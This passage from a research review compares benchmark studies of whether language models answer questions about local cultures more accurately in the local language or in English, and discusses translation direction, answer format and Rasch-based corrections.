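For Iran, the models did about one point better in English than in Persian. Ying and colleagues attribute this to models such as Bloomz-7B, which had little or no Persian in its training data. But Qwen2.5-7B also did no better in Persian, although Llama-3-8B did. Neither Qwen nor Llama did better in Sundanese than in English. *BLEnD* found roughly the same split, as one would expect, since both studies used the same questions.

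Even when asked in the local language, models can do better on questions about the United States than on questions about the local culture. In Spanish, the eight models averaged 73% on the questions about the United States and 68% on the matching questions about Spain.

Ying and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded which neurons (small units of the network) were most active in each layer while the model answered a question. For each question, they then calculated

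$$p=\frac{|N_{local}\setminus N_{en}|}{|N_{local}|}$$

Here $N_{local}$ and $N_{en}$ are the sets of highly active neurons for the local-language and English versions, so $p$ is the share of the local-language neurons that the English version didn't activate. Where a model did better in the local language, this share was usually higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States, though Spanish didn't fit the pattern. The researchers suggest that these neurons give access to knowledge that an English question doesn't fully reach. But a model that gives different answers in two languages will probably use different neurons whatever the reason, so the measurement may only reflect the difference in scores.

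*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lead for the local language on much harder questions. Its 2,610 items are practical problems, such as choosing flowers for a festival, and cover 51 countries and regions in 14 languages. The best setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, got 44.5% right in the original languages and 36.4% in English, a language gap of about −8 points. No other setup was tested in English. Arabic is one of the 14 languages, but the comparison combines all of them into a single figure.

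Translation probably removed useful information from these items. Lin and colleagues wanted models to work out the country from vocabulary, idioms and institutions, so they told their writers not to give explicit hints. An English translation hides some of those clues, as it did for the drinking-age question.

Web search may also have widened the gap, since a question in Serbian is more likely to bring up Serbian pages. Without search, Gemini still got 37.9% right in the original languages, slightly more than it got in English with search. A run in English without search would show how much of the gap comes from search.

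How the researchers selected items can't easily explain why models did better in the local language. If at least two of three models answered a draft item correctly, annotators tried to make it harder, and the final set excluded any item that all 15 setups answered correctly. If these checks used the original language, as seems likely, they reduced the number of correct answers in that language, which should have made English look better by comparison.

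### Results that favour English

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Know About My Nation?* that language models did best in English on facts about nations. They took lists of wars, national leaders, national parks and UNESCO sites in nine countries from English Wikipedia, and added dates and locations mostly from Wikidata. They put these into fixed English question templates with four possible answers, then used Google Translate and GPT-4 to produce versions in six other languages. With 1,760 entities, each covered in four wordings and seven languages, there were 49,280 questions.

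GPT-4 was the strongest of the eight models in the main test. These are its scores in five of the languages, in percent, averaged over all nine countries:

| Questions about | English | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of UNESCO sites | 96.1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 92.2 | 80.8 |
| Locations of national parks | 97.3 | 94.3 | 83.1 | 74.6 | 60.0 |
| Start years of wars | 74.1 | 69.0 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
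| Birth years of leaders | 62.3 | 63.3 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 48.3 |

Because each score covers all nine countries, the Chinese column doesn't show how well GPT-4 answers questions about China in Chinese. But Tanwar and colleagues report that the models often answered questions about a country better in another language than in the country's own. The models also often did better on questions about China, India and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain, so their low scores in Chinese and Hindi don't mean that the models have little information about China and India.

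Facts learned in one language often weren't available in another. Of the UNESCO sites that GPT-4 located correctly in at least one language, it located 63% in all seven. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 14%.

Some of the lower scores look more like trouble with the test than missing knowledge. Llama-2-7B got 3.8% of the UNESCO questions right in Hindi, when guessing would give 25%, so it must usually have failed to produce a usable answer. GPT-4's fall from 97% to 60% on national parks in Chinese may come partly from unfamiliar translations of park and province names. Human raters gave the translations high marks for grammar, fluency and coherence, but did not rate whether they used the usual names. Translated answer options can't explain everything, because GPT-4 also did 14 to 16 points worse in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese than in English on the questions about wars and leaders, where the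 answers are plain years.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional reactions instead of facts. It used scenes that may evoke different feelings in different cultures. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning in East Asia but can look peaceful to people elsewhere. At least five native speakers of each of seven languages chose one of 14 emotions for each scene, and the majority's choice counted as the right answer. On the scenes that included a picture, Gemma-3-27B matched the Japanese answers 30.5% of the time with Japanese prompts and 44.1% with English ones.

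Dai and colleagues separate the instruction from the story and the question, so "prompt language" seems to mean the language of the instruction alone. If so, this isn't a comparison of questions in two languages, and English may have helped for reasons unrelated to culture, as it seemed to in ArabCulture.

Gemma also scored higher on the Japanese scenes with Arabic prompts (39.3%) than with Japanese ones. It is unlikely to have learned more about Japanese feelings from Arabic text than from Japanese text. The Japanese instruction may have lowered the score, perhaps because of how it worded the task or the emotions. Dai and colleagues suggest instead that matching the prompt language to the scenes may bring out stereotypes. They varied the prompt language for only two models, so the result is weak evidence for using English.

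### Results that depend on the country or the format

Each request in *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a cultural mistake as a minor detail, to test whether models notice it without being asked. In a Turkish example, the user plans to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Turkey. The score is the percentage of relevant replies that point out the mistake, as judged by GPT-5.2.

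One study compared local-language and English prompts for seven countries, using ten recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The average scores were almost identical, at 47.48% in the local language and 47.54% in English. The models scored 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. The study's main test includes the United Arab Emirates in Arabic, but the language comparison doesn't.

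A model can know about a taboo and still not mention it. When Choi and colleagues asked about the same 200 sensitivities more directly, the models recognised the problem 83% of the time, compared with 50% when it was a detail in a longer request. The language comparison may therefore reflect how readily models comment on customs as well as what they know. For example, models may offer more advice to someone writing in English about life in Seoul because the writer seems more likely to be a foreigner, though this should also favour English in France, where models did better in the local language.

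*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* is a narrower study that helps to explain the others. It covers the Igbo, most of whom live in southern Nigeria. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions from community sources and asked each one both as multiple choice and as an open question. They tested eight models with prompts in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two.

On multiple-choice questions, every model did significantly worse with mixed prompts than with English ones. With prompts entirely in Igbo, Llama-3.3-70b fell from 99.0% to 46.1%, and AfriqueQwen-14B, which had extra training on African languages, fell from 99.5% to 74.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only about one point.

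The open answers gave a different result. A native speaker graded answers to 59 of the questions, scoring cultural accuracy, language quality and other qualities separately from 0 to 2. When the prompts were mixed instead of English, cultural accuracy didn't change significantly for six of the eight models, but language quality fell significantly for five. Uzor and colleagues conclude that most models lacked the knowledge in both languages, and that switching to Igbo mainly made their writing worse.

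That conclusion is reasonable for most of the models, but their scores for cultural accuracy were so low that using Igbo could hardly reduce them. Four mid-ranked models averaged only about 0.06 to 0.10 out of 2 across all the prompts. This is the opposite of the ceiling effect in Llama's English scores on Arab locations.

Gemini was the only model with noticeable knowledge, and its cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 in Igbo. If that result holds with more questions and more than one rater, Igbo would be the better language for eliciting Gemini's knowledge, even though the multiple-choice test slightly favours English.

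### The language of the question changes the assumed culture

The choice of language can also affect answers to questions that aren't about any culture. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education, with no cultural clues. They gave each request to five open models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers per model in each language.

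They translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. Most answers were assigned to the culture that matched the language of the question. There was no neutral category, so the model may have assigned a culture to some answers that showed none. But translation hid the original language, so something in the content or style must have suggested India or China.

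Fitting the user's country better doesn't always make an answer better. The same models gave their highest-rated advice in English and consistently did worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew.

Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions and gave them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy differed significantly between languages. As a check, they added different random strings of characters to the questions, and accuracy did not differ significantly between strings. Language therefore affects accuracy more than an arbitrary change to the prompt does.

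This shift in the assumed culture should matter most when a question doesn't name the country. In Lin and colleagues' test, asking a question in Vietnamese suggests Vietnam, while asking it in English may suggest the United States. This could explain some of the original languages' 8-point lead. The shift should matter less in Ying and colleagues' test, where every question names the country, though a model could still be biased towards Chinese habits when it answers in Chinese.

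### Which differences in design matter

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Source of the questions | Direction of translation | Type of answer | Better language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Everyday questions, with answers from local people | Into English for non-American questions | Short, open | Local for China and Indonesia, about equal for Iran |
| Lin and colleagues | Practical problems from annotators and GPT-4o | Into English | Short, some multiple choice | Local |
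| Tanwar and colleagues | Templates and lists from English Wikipedia | Out of English | Multiple choice | Usually English |
| Dai and colleagues | Scenes that models rewrote in English | Out of English | One of 14 emotions | English, probably for instructions only |
| Choi and colleagues | Requests that models wrote in the local language and native speakers selected | Into English | Open | Equal on average |
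| Uzor and colleagues | Igbo community sources | Between English and Igbo | Both types | English in multiple choice, little difference in open answers |

The direction of translation fits the results best. Models scored lower in English in the two studies that translated questions into English and found a clear difference between languages, and higher in English in the two that translated questions from English. *Macaron* also fits this pattern, since its English version was written first. Awkward translations could lower a model's scores regardless of which culture the questions are about.

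Ying and colleagues' design can't rule this out. Their questions about China were originally in Chinese and their questions about the United States were originally in English, and in both cases the models did better on average in the original language. Because the original language always matched the culture, we can't tell whether the models did better because of that match or because the questions hadn't been translated.

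Scoring may add to the problem. The accepted answers are words that local people used, and the English test uses their translations. A model that correctly describes an Indonesian snack in English could be marked wrong because the answer list has a different English name for it.

Translation probably doesn't account for the whole lead. In Altakrori and colleagues' test, translating questions into Standard Arabic and back lowered models' scores by only 5.6 points. The Indonesian lead of 15.7 points is much larger, although the models and questions are different. A direct test would have bilingual people in China write questions about China in English and then translate them into Chinese. If models still did better in Chinese, translation couldn't be the reason.

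The type of answer matters too, and the Igbo study gives the clearest evidence because it uses the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87% of the 59 questions that the rater graded, but only 2.3% of its open answers were fully correct. A model that reads the options well can often reject the wrong ones without knowing the custom. Multiple choice therefore rewards reading skill, which is usually stronger in English. For an open question, the model has to recall the custom, and local text may help more with that.

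Whether the questions come from templates matters less than one might expect. *BLEnD* also used shared templates, and in Ying and colleagues' test, models answered its questions better in the local language. Uzor and colleagues point out that some of *BLEnD*'s questions make little sense, such as one about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

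Not all of Lin and colleagues' questions are local in origin either. GPT-4o drafted some of them from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and the annotators for Japanese, Korean and Spanish were Chinese people who had studied those languages.

The source of the answers probably matters more. Facts from English Wikipedia are likely to favour English, as they seemed to in the older benchmark that Keleg and Magdy criticised. But *GEOMLAMA* took its answers from people familiar with each country, and the models it tested still did better in English for China and India.

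The amount of training text helps explain differences between languages within a study, such as Indonesian and Sundanese, but it can't explain why models do well in Chinese in one study and badly in another. In Tanwar and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 14 to 37 points lower in Chinese than in English. In Ying and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and the other models averaged almost 9 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China.

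The age of the models can't explain the disagreement either, because both studies tested Llama-3-8B. It did better in Chinese than in English on Ying and colleagues' questions about China, but it got 80% right in English and 29% in Chinese on Tanwar and colleagues' questions about leaders' birth years. The second result covers leaders of all nine countries, but the choice of countries alone can't explain a 51-point difference. Tanwar and colleagues also tried newer models, including Qwen3-14B, and again found better results in Western languages.

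Stronger models may still have smaller language gaps. In *Macaron*, the gap was much smaller for the strongest models than for open ones, and the recent models in Choi and colleagues' test had no gap on average. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model from 2025, scored 8 points lower in English on Lin and colleagues' questions, so the choice of language can matter even for a strong model.

### Does English hold more commentary on non-European societies?

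Choi and colleagues suggest that the split between European and other countries may arise because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and academic work, is in English. An English prompt might then draw out what a model has learned about a Korean or Turkish taboo better than a prompt in the local language, even if the model was trained on plenty of Korean or Turkish text. They call this observation suggestive, and they didn't measure how much commentary exists in each language.

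The split itself is unlikely to be pure chance. If the three countries with a local-language lead were a random selection from the seven, the probability that they would be exactly the three European ones is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{7}{3}}=\frac{1}{35}\approx 0.029$$

However, the models' general skill in each language follows the same split. Choi and colleagues gave the same ten models a translated exam. Among these seven languages, the models averaged highest in Spanish, German and French (86.0% to 87.7%) and lower in Japanese, Hindi, Turkish and Korean (84.4% to 85.8%). Models may notice more in the languages they handle best. But the exam scores are close, with French only 0.2 points ahead of Japanese, so this explanation is no more certain than the one about commentary.

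The differences are also small. Each country has 100 requests based on only 20 sensitivities, so a few taboos that models recognise better in one language could produce a difference of 1 to 4 points. The judge could also be slightly stricter in some languages than in others.

If the explanation is meant to cover non-European cultures in general, it conflicts with the results for China and Indonesia, where models did much better in the local language. It could still be right about taboos, which travel guides explain to visitors but local people may not write about (the reporting bias that Yin and colleagues suspected). But people have reasons to write in their own language about popular sports teams or the age at which children start preschool.

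Comparing types of taboo would be a better test. If models do better in English because of foreign commentary, the advantage should be largest for manners and symbols and smallest for laws, which governments publish in the local language. Choi and colleagues already sort their requests by type. On average across all ten countries, models detected 56% of the legal problems but only 32% of the symbolic ones, such as unlucky numbers and colours. Repeating that breakdown with English prompts, separately for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, would show whether English helps mainly with the symbolic problems.

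## Separating language skill from cultural knowledge

A model that answers questions about Arab culture less accurately in Arabic than in English may have learned little about the culture from Arabic text, or it may read Arabic less well. Raw scores can't distinguish the two, which is one reason the studies of many countries are hard to reconcile. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose in each language on questions unrelated to local culture, and corrected for that loss. After the correction, models nearly always accessed local knowledge better in the local language, even where the raw scores favoured English. The direction of translation probably exaggerates this advantage, but a newer test suggests part of it is real.

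### Two kinds of question in two languages

Zhang and colleagues tested 79 models in 13 languages and in English, using two kinds of multiple-choice questions. The **culture-specific** questions require knowledge of a country or region, such as its history, laws, religion or food. The researchers took these from existing tests in each language and machine-translated them into English. There are 999 for Arabic and 1,000 for Chinese, but only 73 for Japanese and 75 for Polish.

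The **culture-agnostic** questions, on subjects such as mathematics, need no local knowledge. All 2,058 come from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the English benchmark MMLU, and they are the same in every language. They act as a control. If a model gets a chemistry question right in English and wrong in Arabic, a lack of knowledge about Arab culture can't be the reason.

To put the scores on one scale, the researchers used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It makes the chance of a right answer depend on the ability of whoever takes the test, $\theta$, minus the difficulty of the question, $b$:

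$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta-b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-b$$

Each model gets a separate ability for each kind of question in each language, while a question keeps the same difficulty in both languages. Comparing a question in Arabic with its English version therefore removes the difficulty:

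$$(\theta_{ar}-b)-(\theta_{en}-b)=\theta_{ar}-\theta_{en}$$

The study's three measures are built from differences like this one:

$$\text{GlobalGap}=\theta^{agnostic}_{local}-\theta^{agnostic}_{en}$$

$$\text{LocalGap}=\theta^{specific}_{local}-\theta^{specific}_{en}$$

$$\text{KnowledgeGap}=\text{LocalGap}-\text{GlobalGap}$$

GlobalGap measures general skill in the language. LocalGap mixes that skill with access to cultural knowledge, and KnowledgeGap is meant to isolate the access. All three subtract the English score from the local-language score, so a positive number favours the local language. The language gap in percentage points, used for the other studies, is English minus local.

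The subtraction is fairer in log-odds than in percentages. A loss of 0.77 log-odds takes a model from 60% to 41%, but from 95% to only 90%, so the same weakness in Arabic would look much smaller on easy questions if it were measured in percentages. Otherwise the Rasch model changes little, since its ability estimates correlate with plain accuracy at 0.996 on average within each set of questions. The result therefore depends mainly on subtracting one gap from the other.

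### What the correction does to the Arabic scores

Most models did slightly worse in Arabic than in English on the questions about Arab culture. The two models from the United Arab Emirates, both versions of Jais 2, did much better in Arabic. These are the averages, with GlobalGap calculated from the other two measures:

| Models tested in Arabic | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
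| Two models from the UAE | −0.43 | +0.82 | +1.25 |
| All other models | −0.77 | −0.12 | +0.65 |

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question about Arab culture correctly in English. Its chance in Arabic would be about 77% with the LocalGap of the UAE models and about 57% with that of the other models.

On culture-agnostic questions, the other models lose far more, equivalent to a fall from 60% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues infer that asking in Arabic must help with questions about Arab culture, since the benefit offsets nearly all of this loss. If these models were as good at Arabic as at English, a KnowledgeGap of 0.65 would raise the 60% to about 74%. That score is hypothetical, though, and people using these models today should still expect slightly better answers in English.

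GlobalGap was negative for every model in every language, averaging −0.79, and KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs.

Languages with more digital text had better raw results. LocalGap averaged +0.22 in the group with the most text after English (Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French) and −0.07 in the next group (Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish and Dutch). KnowledgeGap showed no clear trend with the amount of text. Arabic did worse than the rest of its group, with most models having a negative LocalGap.

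Four recent commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had a positive LocalGap in most of the languages, even without the correction. They lost relatively little on culture-agnostic questions, so any benefit of the local language could show up in the raw scores.

### Home models, extra training and size

Models also did better in the language of the region where their developers are based:

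| Models' home region and languages | LocalGap, home models | LocalGap, other models | KnowledgeGap, home models | KnowledgeGap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Chinese | +1.07 | +0.28 | +1.44 | +0.74 |
| UAE: Arabic | +0.82 | −0.12 | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| France: French | +0.70 | +0.38 | +1.05 | +0.75 |
| Europe: French, Polish, Dutch, Greek | +0.23 | +0.05 | +0.64 | +0.64 |

The source of the home models' lead varies by region. In China and France, nearly all of it comes from KnowledgeGap. The UAE models lead the others by 0.94 on LocalGap, of which 0.60 comes from KnowledgeGap and 0.34 from better general skill in Arabic. For the pan-European models, the whole lead comes from general language skill. The Arabic result is based on one family of models, so it can't show that a developer in the region always makes this much difference.

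Extra training in a language can also improve a model's skill in that language without improving its access to cultural knowledge. AceGPT-v2-8B, a smaller relative of the Arabic-adapted model in Naous and Xu's extraction test, had a LocalGap of +0.31 in Arabic, equivalent to scoring 60% in English and 67% in Arabic. Its GlobalGap was 0.52 better than the average general-purpose model's, but its KnowledgeGap was 0.16 worse. A Persian model showed a similar drop in KnowledgeGap, while two Greek models and a Polish one improved on all three measures.

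This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra Arabic training, because the baseline is the average of general models of many sizes, not the model that AceGPT's developers started from. AceGPT might already have differed from the baseline before that training. Testing the starting model too would show what the training changed.

Model size had a less consistent effect. In the four families that Zhang and colleagues compared, LocalGap generally rose with size, steeply in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 but hardly at all in Qwen3. KnowledgeGap rose at first and then levelled off or fell in some families, peaking at around 9 billion parameters in Qwen3.5.

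### Translation in opposite directions

The weak point of the design is that the culture-agnostic questions were translated from English, while the cultural ones were translated into English. Each kind of question was therefore originally written in the language where the study finds, or infers, an advantage.

To see the effect, suppose that translation makes questions a little harder. Write $t_a$ for the difficulty it adds to the agnostic questions in Arabic, and $t_s$ for the difficulty it adds to the cultural questions in English. The study then measures

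$$\text{GlobalGap}_{measured}=\text{GlobalGap}_{true}-t_a$$

$$\text{LocalGap}_{measured}=\text{LocalGap}_{true}+t_s$$

$$\text{KnowledgeGap}_{measured}=\text{KnowledgeGap}_{true}+t_a+t_s$$

The two losses add together. If each were 0.3, they would account for 0.6 of the 0.65 that Zhang and colleagues found for most models in Arabic. This argument is based on the study's design, and the study doesn't measure the size of either loss.

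Altakrori and colleagues translated English questions into Standard Arabic and back, which lowered scores by 5.6 points, or 0.23 in log-odds. Because the questions were translated once in each direction, this drop roughly estimates $t_a+t_s$. Subtracting it from the KnowledgeGap of 0.65 leaves about 0.4, so translation losses of this size would explain about a third of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because the models and questions were different.

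Scores also depend on whether a human or a language model translated the test. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that choose between fixed options, using human and language-model translations of the same English items. Scores were higher on the language model's translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the average score was 91.2% in English, 87.1% in the language model's translations and 81.2% in the human ones.

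On XNLI, the models scored about 0.4 log-odds lower than in English with one translator and 0.9 lower with the other. Switching translators would therefore change a GlobalGap based on these items by almost half a unit, and KnowledgeGap by the same amount, without any change in the models' language skill.

The finding may also weaken half of the objection. Du and colleagues suggest that language models produce translations that stay close to the source and are easy for other models to read. If this also holds for translations into English, the cultural questions might have become easier in English, which would make the measured KnowledgeGap too small. The experiment covered only translations out of English, so it can't show whether this happens.

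### How well did the researchers guard against this?

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the English translation of each cultural question from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and kept only the questions that scored 3. The share of poor translations was 1.8% for Arabic and ranged from zero for Telugu to 7% for Nepali. The raters also marked whether each question needed local knowledge.

This check should have removed the worst errors. But each set took about two hours, so a set of 1,000 questions allowed about seven seconds to read each question and its four options in two languages. A faithful translation can also be harder than the original if it uses an unfamiliar English name for a local institution. The check covered only the cultural questions, so any loss in the Arabic versions of the agnostic questions would remain.

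In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether questions keep the same difficulty after translation, as the Rasch model assumes. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 103 small language models on Global MMLU, the source of Zhang and colleagues' agnostic questions. On average across six languages, none of them Arabic, 31.8% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The share ranged from 21% to 69% and was highest in Swahili. Scientific questions were more stable than others.

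These shifts affect GlobalGap less than might be expected from the numbers, because it is an average over 2,058 questions, and a question that becomes harder can offset one that becomes easier. A translation that makes every question slightly harder is a bigger problem, because its effect on the scores is indistinguishable from that of weaker Arabic. Dhar and colleagues couldn't detect this either, because they removed each language's overall difficulty before looking for odd questions.

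The agnostic set may also contain questions that depend on American culture. Thellmann and colleagues report that in a smaller version of Global MMLU, a question counts as agnostic if more than half of the raters think it requires no cultural knowledge. When they had GPT-5.2 label questions as agnostic or culturally sensitive, it missed 38% of the sensitive ones and often overlooked implicit American context. A few questions with American context in the agnostic set would favour English and make the KnowledgeGap larger.

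Test questions in the training data could have a similar effect. MMLU has been public in English for years, and the tests that supplied the Arabic and Chinese cultural questions were both public by 2024, before many of the models came out. If a model's training data included a question, it most likely included the original version, which is in English for the agnostic questions and in Arabic or Chinese for the cultural ones. Leaks of both kinds of question would therefore raise KnowledgeGap, as translation losses do. They might also explain part of the lead of Chinese and Emirati models, whose developers have more reason to collect local exam material.

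The control questions need to be written in the local language originally as well. Hupkes and Bogoychev translated both local and English questions, but this doesn't solve the problem because each question is still untranslated only in the language that matches its culture.

### When every question starts in the local language

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' study, but *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing control. It contains more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, including local questions about mathematics and physics. GPT-5.5 translated all of them into English, so the cultural questions and the mathematics and physics questions were translated in the same direction. If translation errors and the leaking of original questions into training data affect both kinds equally, their effects cancel when the score gap between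 languages for one kind is subtracted from the gap for the other.

Romanou and colleagues also sorted the questions about particular places into groups. "Anchored" facts, such as a capital city, are widely documented in English. "Embedded" facts, such as the name of a traditional instrument, appear mainly in local sources. A third group covers questions whose answers vary between countries, such as speed limits. The instruction named the country in both languages, so models did not have to guess which country a question was about.

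The table converts the published average accuracies into log-odds, again as local minus English. The last two columns correspond to KnowledgeGap:

| Model | Agnostic questions | Anchored facts | Embedded facts | Anchored minus agnostic | Embedded minus agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.33 | +0.35 | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.42 | +0.12 | +0.27 |
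| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.27 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.28 | −0.01 | +0.34 |
| Gemma 4-31B | −0.06 | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.42 |

The first column supports the translation objection. In Zhang and colleagues' study, every model did better in English on agnostic questions, but here three of the four commercial models did better in the original languages. Gemini scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English. Gemini is unlikely to be better at physics in Amharic or Telugu than in English, so the English translations have probably lost something, or the originals were in its training data.

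The last column shows that an advantage remains on embedded facts after the subtraction. For the first five models, it is between 0.2 and 0.35, less than half of the 0.65 to 0.77 typical in Zhang and colleagues' study. Starting from 60%, an advantage of this size would add 5 to 8 points. On anchored facts, the advantage is close to zero for most models. This fits the idea that local text helps most with facts that rarely appear in English text.

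The comparison has its own weaknesses. The models and languages differ from those in the earlier study, and converting average accuracies to log-odds is less exact than fitting the Rasch model. The "embedded" label also depends on GPT-5.5's judgement that English sources cover a fact poorly, which builds some advantage for the local language into the category. Translation may damage a question about a local dance more than one about physics, in which case the subtraction removes too little. Another 28,000 questions, about an eighth of the total, concern language and linguistics, and a question about spelling or grammar may stop making sense in English.

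Guessing causes trouble for the weakest models. The Rasch model allows a score to fall to zero, but a model that guesses among four options still gets about 25% right. A larger formula in Dhar and colleagues' study adds a guessing rate $c$:

$$P(\text{correct})=c+(1-c)\,\sigma(a(\theta-b))$$

Here $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model scoring near the 25% floor can't lose much more by switching language, so its loss on hard cultural questions looks small. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, got 35.4% of the embedded questions right in English and 29.5% in the original languages. Its advantage on embedded facts is 0.39 when calculated as in the table, but 0.21 with $c$ set to 25% and $a$ to 1. The same adjustment slightly raises the figures for Gemini and GPT-5.5, so guessing can't explain the advantage in strong models.

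Romanou and colleagues made their own correction, which seems to point the other way. They took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and calculated the share it got wrong in the original language. For 16 of 20 open models, this share was higher on questions about particular places than on agnostic ones, by up to 5.8 points. That suggests local knowledge is slightly harder for models to retrieve in the local language. But the model with the largest difference, Qwen3-32B, got only 57% of the local questions right in English, compared with 72% of the agnostic ones. A larger share of its right answers on local questions were therefore probably lucky guesses, which often become wrong answers when the wording changes.

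They also found no reliable evidence that larger open models have a smaller gap between English and the original language on agnostic questions. The estimated gap shrank slightly with size, but the margin of error was wide. This result gives little support to Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that LocalGap rises with size because bigger models handle the language better.

### Which language the strongest models do better in

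For a user, the raw scores matter more than the corrected ones, and both studies found the same pattern for the strongest models. On all the questions about particular places, the four commercial models in Romanou and colleagues' test scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original languages than in English. For each model, the original language had a statistically significant lead in 44 to 60 of the 88 or 89 languages tested. English had a significant lead in only two cases, both for Claude. Most of the open models did better in English.

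Part of the commercial models' lead must come from what the English questions lost in translation, though. Gemini's 5.6-point lead on agnostic questions gives some idea of how large that part could be. Someone who writes a clear question in English avoids this loss.

Across 22 models, the average score on questions about six countries was 1.2 points lower in Arabic than in English. That is close to the loss of about 3 points implied by Zhang and colleagues' result for models from outside the region. The average was 0.1 points higher in Arabic for Egypt, but it was 0.4 points lower for Jordan, 2.6 lower for Morocco and 3.5 lower for the UAE. The UAE had only 77 questions, so its gap amounts to fewer than three answers.
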